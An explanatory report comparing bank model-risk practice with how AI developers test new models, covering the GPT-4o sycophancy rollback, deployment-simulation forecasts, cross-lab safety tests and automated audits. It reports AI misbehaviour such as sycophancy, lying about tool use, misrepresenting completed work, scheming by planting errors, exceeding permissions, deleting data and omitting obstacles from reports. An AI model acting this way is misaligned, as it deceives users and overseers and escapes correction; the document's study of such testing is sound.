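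Banks have gone ahead in the meantime. Quartz reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy, later in the year, agents that could work for hours without human intervention. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit these systems, but that not replacing it was dangerous.

Examiners have started to fill the gap. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to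 contain AI risks.

### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. It applies the framework mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the 2026 guidance already covers the rest. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars.

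| Pillar | What examiners consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits the system to take |
| Risk | What could happen if an output or action is wrong |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | How the bank would detect, contain and recover from a failure |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

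The main principle is that controls should become stronger as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC suggests judging an agent by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

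This differs from the approach the OCC took with the other agencies in April. Under the 2026 guidance, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and software that follows fixed rules with no underlying theory doesn't count as a model. The rules-based agent could therefore fall outside the guidance but still deserve strict controls under the new framework. The new approach makes more sense for agents because a payment to the wrong account costs the same whether a neural network or a simple script sent it.

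A "human in the loop" reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" watches the system at work and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists autonomy, operating volume, and whether an action can be reversed among the factors that may decide which form of supervision to use. Volume matters because a person can't approve every transaction when an agent handles thousands of small ones an hour.

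The OCC treats some model risk principles as useful for these systems, but allows banks to adapt how widely, how often and how independently they apply them. One reason is that generative systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can produce different results. A validator who tests a scorecard on an applicant needs to do so only once. With an agent, one success is a sample of one. If an agent handles the same request correctly in n independent runs, the validator can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate on that request is below

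1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 test runs without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is still almost 10 percent at 95 percent confidence, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 error-free runs. The validator may also learn little from those runs about how the system would handle a different request.

Another reason is that vendors keep updating their models. After an update, the 299 runs describe a system the bank no longer uses. The bank could repeat them all, but if the vendor releases a new version every month, the bank will need automated tests and some rule for deciding which updates call for a fuller review. It may also need to monitor the model more closely in use. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which an average would hide.

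The framework sets no requirements for banks. Nearly every item describes something a bank "may" do, and the OCC doesn't require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC also expects to revise the text regularly. But banks now know what examiners are likely to ask, such as whether a bank that lets an agent move money has written down the agent's permissions.

### Is an AI system a model?

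Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, warned in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that forcing AI into existing rules for models could be a category error. His example comes from before the 2008 financial crisis, when investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as about equally safe. The rating covered both solid corporate debt and complicated securities made from risky mortgages, and people didn't see the difference until the securities lost money.

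Banks have separate rules for models, software and services they buy from other companies. Hsu points out that ChatGPT resembles all three. It calculates outputs from inputs as a model does, carries out tasks as software does, and comes from an outside supplier. A bank that applied only its model rules would neglect the risks of letting the system act and of depending on the supplier. Hsu thinks all three sets of rules together could still fail if none of them dealt with what is new about AI, such as a user's ability to misuse it with a cleverly worded request.

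Hsu also claims that standard validation techniques can't be applied to generative AI, and that banks should instead use "evals", which are sets of tests that measure an AI system's performance. This is too strong in general. If a bank uses a language model to copy borrowers' incomes from payslips into a form, validators can check 1,000 of the entries against the payslips, and this eval is very close to outcomes analysis. Hsu's claim is more convincing for an assistant that staff can ask anything, because no set of test questions will cover everything they might ask.

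Hsu objects to the framework but includes champion–challenger testing in a list of useful practices at leading institutions. The two positions are consistent, since a bank can use the technique without adopting the rules around it. The bank runs a second AI model in parallel and compares the two models' responses to look for inconsistency, made-up facts and misuse. Usually no later outcome shows which answer was right, so the second model serves only as a benchmark.

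Kelly thinks the principles of model risk management extend to generative and agentic AI, though she agrees that banks also need legal, ethical and technical controls from other fields. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* takes a similar view of the principles behind model risk and third-party risk management. Patrick Harker (2026), who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

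Part of the dispute is about what a bank would be validating. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* that most banks had avoided validating Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, by calling it a productivity tool. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such assistants by default before the 2011 guidance was withdrawn. But the head of AI at another large bank said, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications.

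Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but he wants banks to classify both the AI system and each application built on it as models and to validate them before use. He says real-time testing supports this advice, but he has kept the results confidential. He also recommends a library of approved prompts, which would narrow the range of requests that validators have to test.

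Sharma has the better argument when a bank is judging a particular application. A bank may be unable to say whether a foundation model is sound in general, but it can test whether an assistant summarises loan files without leaving out missed payments. The bank that refuses to validate Copilot is right that such a test wouldn't show how the assistant behaves on every other task. This is a reason to limit the assistant to tasks on which it has been tested, just as validators already restrict the use of lending models with known weaknesses.

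### Challengers that can stop an agent

Kelly goes beyond parallel comparison and proposes that banks run challenger agents that test the primary agent, offer alternatives to its key decisions and, if necessary, shut it off. The monitoring system would record each alternative, how uncertain the challenger was, and every decision the challenger questioned, overturned or blocked. If the primary agent changed its own workflow, human designers and challenger agents would review the change. Rules would specify when a person had to make the final decision.

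This gives the challenger a new role, because it can interfere with the champion's decisions. Its mistakes can therefore do harm even when the champion is right. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 payments a day, of which 10 are wrong. A challenger that stops 90 percent of the wrong payments and 1 percent of the correct ones will catch nine errors and hold up about 100 good payments. Staff would have to examine about 109 stopped payments a day, and only about 8 percent would be real errors. After a few weeks, they might start releasing payments without checking them properly.

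If a bank can't recover a payment, a challenger that reads the log an hour later can only report the loss. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that if review can't intercept an action, no amount of detection can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. That assumption doesn't hold for a challenger that must approve each payment before it leaves the bank, but requiring approval slows every payment.

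Nagaraj and Lee also show that adding agents can't diversify away a risk that comes from a foundation model they all share. If a flaw in that model makes agents accept one kind of forged invoice, every challenger built on it will accept the forgery too, however many the bank adds. Their numbers are illustrative and don't measure how large this shared risk is at real banks, but the result gives a bank a reason to ask which model a proposed challenger runs on before paying for it.

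### What banks do in practice

Risk.net surveyed 44 banks in 2026 and lists the main findings in *Model risk*. Most have set up AI governance committees, but responsibility is fragmented, and they are building these arrangements alongside model risk management. The model risk teams in the survey had a growing AI workload but no more resources. Another Risk.net article, *Banks split over AI risk management*, describes how some banks give AI to specialist model risk teams while others treat it as a risk for senior leaders to oversee.

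Almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. One method is to have a second language model grade the first model's answers. Few banks let the grader approve a system on its own. This caution is sensible, because a grader with the same blind spots as the system would give high marks to the answers that most need a person's attention.

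Most banks know much less about whether their human reviewers are effective. Sharma calls human review the most important control against made-up answers, but WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks use tools to measure how well such controls work. Among global systemically important banks, which are so large that their failure could threaten the world's financial system, four of the six that answered do so, using measures such as how many errors reviewers detect and how often they escalate a case. A bank could get a better idea of how far to rely on its reviewers by slipping known mistakes into the work they check and counting how many they catch.

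Record-keeping is weak too. About a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, as WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports. Roughly half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate incidents. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output from the models it uses.

A bank that didn't keep its employees' requests to an AI assistant also can't rerun them when the vendor releases a new version, so it has to rely on invented test questions or wait for users to notice a change. Keeping every request is risky because many will contain customers' personal data, but a bank could store a random sample with names and account numbers removed.

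Many banks in the study also had no documented plan for what to do if one of their most important models failed. This finding covers all kinds of models, but the problem is likely to be worse for agents. If a credit model breaks, the bank can fall back on an older scorecard or on loan officers, but a bank that has given a whole process to an agent may no longer have enough trained staff to take over.

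The study is small, so a fifth of respondents is at most nine banks, and banks that are proud of their controls may have been more willing to answer. A survey of current practice might also miss investment in controls that are not yet in use. WatersTechnology reports that Citi has won 33 US patents this year on ways to test, route, monitor and shut down AI agents, which is evidence that Citi has designed these controls but not that it uses them.

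International standards are still at the consultation stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has asked for comments on twelve sound practices for adopting AI. Kelly's list of the practices includes clear accountability, data governance, explainability, performance management, human oversight and control of outside suppliers. It doesn't list independent validation or comparison with a second model separately, though a bank could include both under performance management.

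### Using AI to validate other models

Banks can also use AI agents to validate models. For an ordinary credit model, an agent could read the developer's documents, run tests and draft findings. The usual way to judge such an agent would be to compare its work with earlier work by human validators. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that this comparison can credit the agent with improvements it didn't cause. To introduce an agent, a bank usually has to organize its records and automate its routine tests, and those changes improve validation by themselves.

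JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet formula illustrates the problem. Suppose the bank had installed an AI agent at the same time as a simple program that recalculated the figures, and the agent had repeated the program's warning in a well-written report. In a before-and-after comparison, the discovery would have looked like the agent's success.

Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore proposes an extra stage. The bank first builds a workflow of automated tests without a language model and compares it with its current practice. It then adds an agent for one task and keeps everything else the same. The agent gets credit for detection only when it finds a fault that the automated tests did not report. It can also save staff time by explaining known faults, which the bank measures separately in hours. If an agent's discovery can be turned into an automated test, the bank adds the test to the workflow, credits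 the agent once, and uses the improved workflow as the comparison in the next round.

The agent cannot waive a test or approve a model. It must treat the developer's documents as evidence to check, never as instructions, because a document could contain text written to manipulate it.

To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit scorecard with five faults spread among them. The automated tests report three. One version, for example, has a wrong weight that raises a risky applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the approval cutoff of 550. Finding the other two faults requires a closer reading of the evidence. In one, the developer calls the model's calibration acceptable, although the model predicted 20 defaults in one group and 45 borrowers defaulted. Some versions also contain decoys, which are harmless differences that a careless reviewer might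 report as faults.

Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripted reviewers to use in place of real agents and scored them in two ways. One reviewer was ideal, and each of the other four had a known flaw.

| Scripted reviewer | Cases judged correctly, ordinary scoring | Faults found, ordinary scoring | Faults found beyond the automated tests | Flaw exposed by the new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
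| Repeats the automated report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Adds no detection |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Flags harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | False alarms on 9 of 14 decoys |
| Believes the developer | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false claims |

Ordinary scoring gives the four flawed reviewers identical marks, and the automated tests had already reported every fault they found. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added an automated calibration check to the workflow. The reviewer that only repeats the automated report went from four correct cases to five, and from three faults found to four, although the reviewer itself had not changed. A bank that upgraded its ordinary tests and its AI agent in the same year could easily mistake an improvement in the tests for an improvement in the agent.

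The results show that the scoring method can distinguish these five scripts, but not how often real agents make such mistakes. The same person also wrote the scripts, the faults and the marking rules. Earlier versions of the evaluation passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects between them. In one, the program meant to compare two scorecards never ran the one under test, so every comparison passed. In another, both scorecards used the same code, so they shared any error in it.

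An agent that finds extra faults may still not be worth its cost. The break-even number of staff hours it must save on each validation is

h = (C/N + c) ÷ r

where C is the fixed cost of introducing the agent, N the number of validations, c the additional cost of each one apart from labour, and r the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an additional $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the agent must save 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 of them, but only 14 hours if it does 50. Time that staff spend checking and correcting the agent's work counts against the saving.

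Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot in which a real agent would review 24 submissions drawn from 12 independently written families of cases. Two validators would mark its work without knowing whether an agent had taken part, and a missing or unusable answer would count as missing every fault. Even if the agent made no serious errors in any of the 12 families, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 22 percent.

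## Which comparisons between models do AI developers already run?

AI developers already run versions of the live split, the shadow run and benchmarking, much as lenders do, to compare each new model with the one it will replace. Scoring is the weak point, because developers have no repayment record to show which model did better. They have to use substitutes, such as ratings of each answer by users or another model.

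### Trials on a share of users

The nearest counterpart to a live split is an A/B test, in which a developer tries the new model on some of its users. OpenAI described how it tests ChatGPT models this way in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Once a candidate has passed the safety checks, a small number of users try it. OpenAI then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer when shown both, and how they use the product.

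In April 2025, this test favoured an updated version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had to withdraw within days. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

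OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each candidate, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the release process had no test for it. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and released the update.

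The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

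In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that launching was "the wrong call".

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because users probably did like the new model and a larger sample would only have measured their liking more precisely. The test also used the same measure as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved, much as a credit model looks good on the loans used to build it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators so that answers look better without being better. Users also rate an answer when they read it. If someone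 quits a job because ChatGPT praised a bad plan, the harm comes months later and OpenAI's figures never include it.

A promotion rule could set a separate limit for each kind of misbehaviour, so that popularity can't make up for flattery, but it would catch only faults that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it would have passed the April update under that rule too. Only the expert testers could respond to a fault nobody had listed. In bank supervisors' terms, they had competence but not influence, so their doubts did not amount to effective challenge. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated tests and the A/B test outweigh those doubts.

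Testers' doubts are easier to judge in hindsight. If expert testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, a developer can't withhold all of those. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' doubts were justified. It could find out by recording each objection and what happened after release, as banks are supposed to do with overrides.

OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems with traits such as deception, reliability and personality, even when the A/B test looks good. It had previously used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track overall progress. It also promised sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. Volunteers are a good source of detailed complaints, but because they choose to take part, their results don't reliably show how often a fault will affect ordinary users.

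Developers can recover from a bad model faster than lenders can. OpenAI could withdraw the model in a day, whereas a lender that promotes a bad model is left for years with the loans it made using that model.

### Replaying conversations before release

A developer can also test a candidate on real conversations without showing anyone its answers. OpenAI researchers first posted about such tests in December 2025 and now call the method deployment simulation. In lending terms, it is mostly a replay, because it uses past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

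The researchers take a random user message from recent traffic, along with the conversation before it, and delete the old model's reply. The candidate model writes a new one. A grader model then checks the new reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast for the candidate. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

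Replay suits chatbots better than loans in one respect, because the grader can immediately score every reply the candidate writes. However, the score is a judgement rather than an observed outcome.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
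| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple (first row). Its worst miss was on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

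OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, in 13 of these cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7.

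A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, was harder to beat. It was less accurate than replay for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no less accurate on average. Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor for those behaviours, and a developer doesn't know before a release which ones they will be. Replay is useful as a warning that something may change, but the evidence that it predicts rates better than assuming they will stay the same is weak.

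The researchers fixed these forecasts before they looked at the real rates, which is good practice. But they had revised the method after GPT-5.4's release, so OpenAI could not have used these exact numbers to decide whether to release the model.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. A perfect simulation would have reproduced GPT-5.4's real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation. FICO advises the same kind of check, running the champion in every arm of a test before adding a challenger. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was running the models through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

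Rare misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing a case. Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. In their audit of real traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed they would spot any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, they could therefore expect to notice behaviour that occurs roughly once in 35,000 replies. A model that sabotages work only in unusual circumstances could easily do so less often than that.

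Another limit is that the same grader marks both the forecast and the real traffic, so if it misses half of all deceptive replies in each, the forecast will still look accurate. To detect deception, the grader relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not stay readable. OpenAI also left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and people who don't share their data for training, and the model may behave differently in any of these cases.

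### Why replay is harder with agents

An applicant's income is the same whichever model scores the application, but each action an agent takes changes what it sees next. Suppose that in a recorded session the old model opened a file, read an error message and fixed one line of code. If the candidate model deletes the file instead, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

If a candidate has a 98 percent chance of staying on the recorded path at each step, it has only a 13 percent chance of still being on it after 100 steps, and many agent sessions involve hundreds of actions. The developer can't let the candidate act on live systems either, because the test itself could leak data or destroy files.

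Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the response to each action. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past actions and responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

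When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, misbehaviour rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, because the same model will often repeat what it did before. When a candidate model tries something new, the simulator has little information on which to base its response, and these new actions are the most important ones to test. The simulator's response can also be convincing but wrong. For example, it might return a plausible success message for a command that would really have wiped a database.

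OpenAI has used the method since then. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and the model drew about half as many high-severity warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has also built tests from failures in real use. After a series of incidents, it paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks, then turned the failures it had observed into tests. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks.

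### Testing rivals' models

Banks check a model against one built elsewhere, and European supervisors have many banks value the same hypothetical portfolios. AI developers have begun to do something similar. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, but they did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are requests written to bypass a model's safety training.

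In the tests for made-up facts, how the models compare depends on the measure used. The Claude models gave few false answers but refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On one set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

A test of how often models make up facts needs a rule to account for refusals, such as comparing models at the same refusal rate. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions, another answers all of them, and each gets half of its answers right. The first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives 50, so the first ranks higher if the developer counts errors, and the second ranks higher if the developer counts correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses two, the first model ranks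 higher, with −15 points to the second's −50. If an error loses only half a point, the second ranks higher, with 25 points to the first's 7.5. Lenders avoid the same problem by comparing default rates at a fixed approval rate.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deception. It put each model through 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each. In one, the agent has to tidy up a program that scores an evaluation, and has information that its research funding depends on a low score. The job tests whether the agent will plant errors that look like accidents. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting.

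OpenAI warns that these are not like-for-like comparisons, partly because it developed many of the tests against its own models. A test set made from one model's failures is biased against that model. If two models independently fail on a tenth of all prompts, the first will score very badly on a set of its own failures, while the second will fail on only a tenth of them. The two companies' models still performed almost the same in the scheming tests.

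Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models and found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the results also showed room for improvement in its models, for example in their willingness to help with misuse. All the models tested were already on the market, so neither company could have used the results to block a release.

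### Automated audits of many models

Anthropic had adapted automated auditing agents for its half of the exercise, and in October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool of this kind. An AI auditor plays the user and the surroundings in an invented situation and talks to the model under test over many turns. Another model scores the transcript. In a first run on 14 models, Petri found problems such as deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

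Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. Version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator. Mitchell reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. To make the tests harder for a model to recognise, an add-on called Dish runs them with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

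Petri starts every model in the same scenario, but the auditor reacts to what the model does, so two models can end up in very different conversations. The European portfolio exercise, by contrast, gives every model an identical test. Petri's approach is better for finding problems but worse for measuring small differences between models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared Petri's ranking of models with one from a different test. They replayed 10,000 ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through 15 models from four developers, and had an OpenAI model judge every reply. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and both tests ranked the same model higher in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

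It's surprising that short, everyday chats give almost the same ranking as long, invented scenarios about deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Everyday faults may be a sign of more serious ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily. They don't know which is right, so for now a good overall Petri score is weak evidence that a model won't do something rare and dangerous.

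They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching judges barely changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out this bias. A judge from another company would have made the check more convincing.

WildChat lets outsiders run a replay without a developer's private data. For three GPT-5 models, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which hardly appear in old chats.

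Hand-built scenarios can reveal some kinds of misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from leading developers that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Case studies like these show that a model can misbehave in a certain way, but they don't give a rate of misbehavior that a developer could compare between two versions.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

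Developers also run the same tests on a new model and its predecessor, much as a bank scores the original and adjusted versions of a model on the same outcomes. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" at launch and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave each model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it would exceed its permissions. Without the live product's safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data, 89 percent less often than Sol.

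Both are large improvements. But in its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI said it was still investigating a trend in how well overseers can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. A model might behave better but be harder to monitor, and "most aligned" refers only to its behavior.

A new version can also improve in one way and get worse in another. For example, it might take fewer improper actions while working but more often fail to mention obstacles, such as a missing file.

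A single score can hide a change in the kinds of faults a model commits. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated tasks, the old version takes 10 improper actions and fails to mention 20 obstacles, while the new version takes 4 improper actions and fails to mention 26 obstacles. Both have 30 faults, so the total shows no change. If an improper action counts five times as much as an omission, the weighted total falls from 70 to 46. If an omission counts five times as much, it rises from 110 to 134. Any overall verdict depends on how the faults are weighted, and most verdicts are given without the weights.

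There is a good case for giving omissions a lot of weight, because people who supervise an agent learn about many problems from its own reports. If the agent reports fewer problems, it may have fewer or may be reporting a smaller share of them. Developers should therefore set a limit for each behaviour before testing and report each result separately. When considering a new version to process invoices, a bank that already checks every file itself might accept more unreported obstacles than one that does not.

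A developer might reduce such omissions by instructing the agent to report every obstacle. FICO counts the business rules around a scorecard as part of the champion, and a developer should likewise test the model together with its instructions. A company that runs the same model in its own software without those instructions may get more omissions than the developer's tests found.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

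All these comparisons start from a list of behaviours to measure. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's pre-release tests because sycophancy wasn't on the list, so developers also need ways to find changes they didn't expect.

Replay can help detect kinds of misbehaviour that earlier models didn't show. Before estimating any rates, Williams and colleagues have an automated auditor read the candidate's replies and look for them. When they later ran the auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared in that model. This is only one success, since they knew of no other new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, and it was an easy case because calculator hacking was fairly common.

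A developer can also give both versions the same prompts and ask a third model to describe how their answers differ. For example, the new version might apologise less or claim more often to have checked its work. Some apparent differences may be due to chance, so the developer should test each one on fresh prompts.

A developer should also look at which prompts cause failures, as lenders do in a swap-set analysis. Suppose each version misbehaves on 40 prompts out of 10,000, but only 10 of these are the same. The failure rate hasn't changed, but the new version fails on 30 prompts where the old one did not. Some of this difference is random, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the old version twice shows how much random difference to expect. If those two runs also share only 10 failures, the new version probably behaves no differently from the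 old one.

In model diffing, researchers with access to the internals of two versions of a model search for differences before they show up in any answer. In one method, they feed the same text to both versions and record the internal activity as long lists of numbers. They then train a small network, called a crosscoder, to break the activity of both versions into a shared set of features, each of which responds to something in the text, such as computer code or a polite refusal. If a feature is strong in the new version and almost absent from the old one, researchers look at the text that activates it, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

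That last step matters because crosscoders can wrongly label a shared feature as new, and a feature may not affect what the model does. The method also requires both versions' weights (the numbers that training produces), so for most leading models only the developer can use it.

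## Can a challenger expose misbehaviour when there is no answer key?

A challenger can expose some misbehaviour without an answer key, because people can investigate the cases where it disagrees with the champion. The method fails when both models make the same mistake, as language models often do.

### Failures that leave no record

A lender eventually finds out whether its borrowers repaid, but someone who relies on an AI agent may never find out whether it did its work. Skilful deception also leaves fewer bad outcomes on record than clumsy deception. Suppose an agent reports checking 200 invoices when it checked only 20. If the other 180 are correct, nobody investigates. If one is a forgery, the company may discover the loss months later without connecting it to the agent's report.

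Lenders also lack some outcomes, because they can't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. They can find out by approving a few applicants they would normally refuse. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to pick finished jobs at random and redo them from scratch. This can cost as much as doing the work without the agent, and if the agent's report is false, it may mislead the investigator too.

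Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tested the same language model on a task with a right answer and a task without one. In the first, they described a borrower who earned €60,000 a year and owed €24,000 a year in debt payments, and gave the model rules that classed a debt-to-income ratio of 40 percent as medium risk. They asked 100 times with each wording of the question and could count every "high risk" answer as an error. The error rate depended strongly on the wording. In the second, they asked 50 times for the best music album ever. At the lowest randomness setting they used, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90 percent of the time, but when the user was described as American, *Abbey Road* became the most common answer, at 64 percent. They could measure how much the answers had changed, but not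 whether they had become worse. A team monitoring an AI system without an answer key can likewise detect change more easily than error.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Human review is the most direct substitute for an answer key. People can recognise a fault that nobody has listed, as OpenAI's expert testers nearly did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But review is slow, and reviewers may not be able to tell whether a long mathematical argument or a large program is sound. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that mistakes become harder to find as models become more capable, which may lead people to leave more of the checking to other models.

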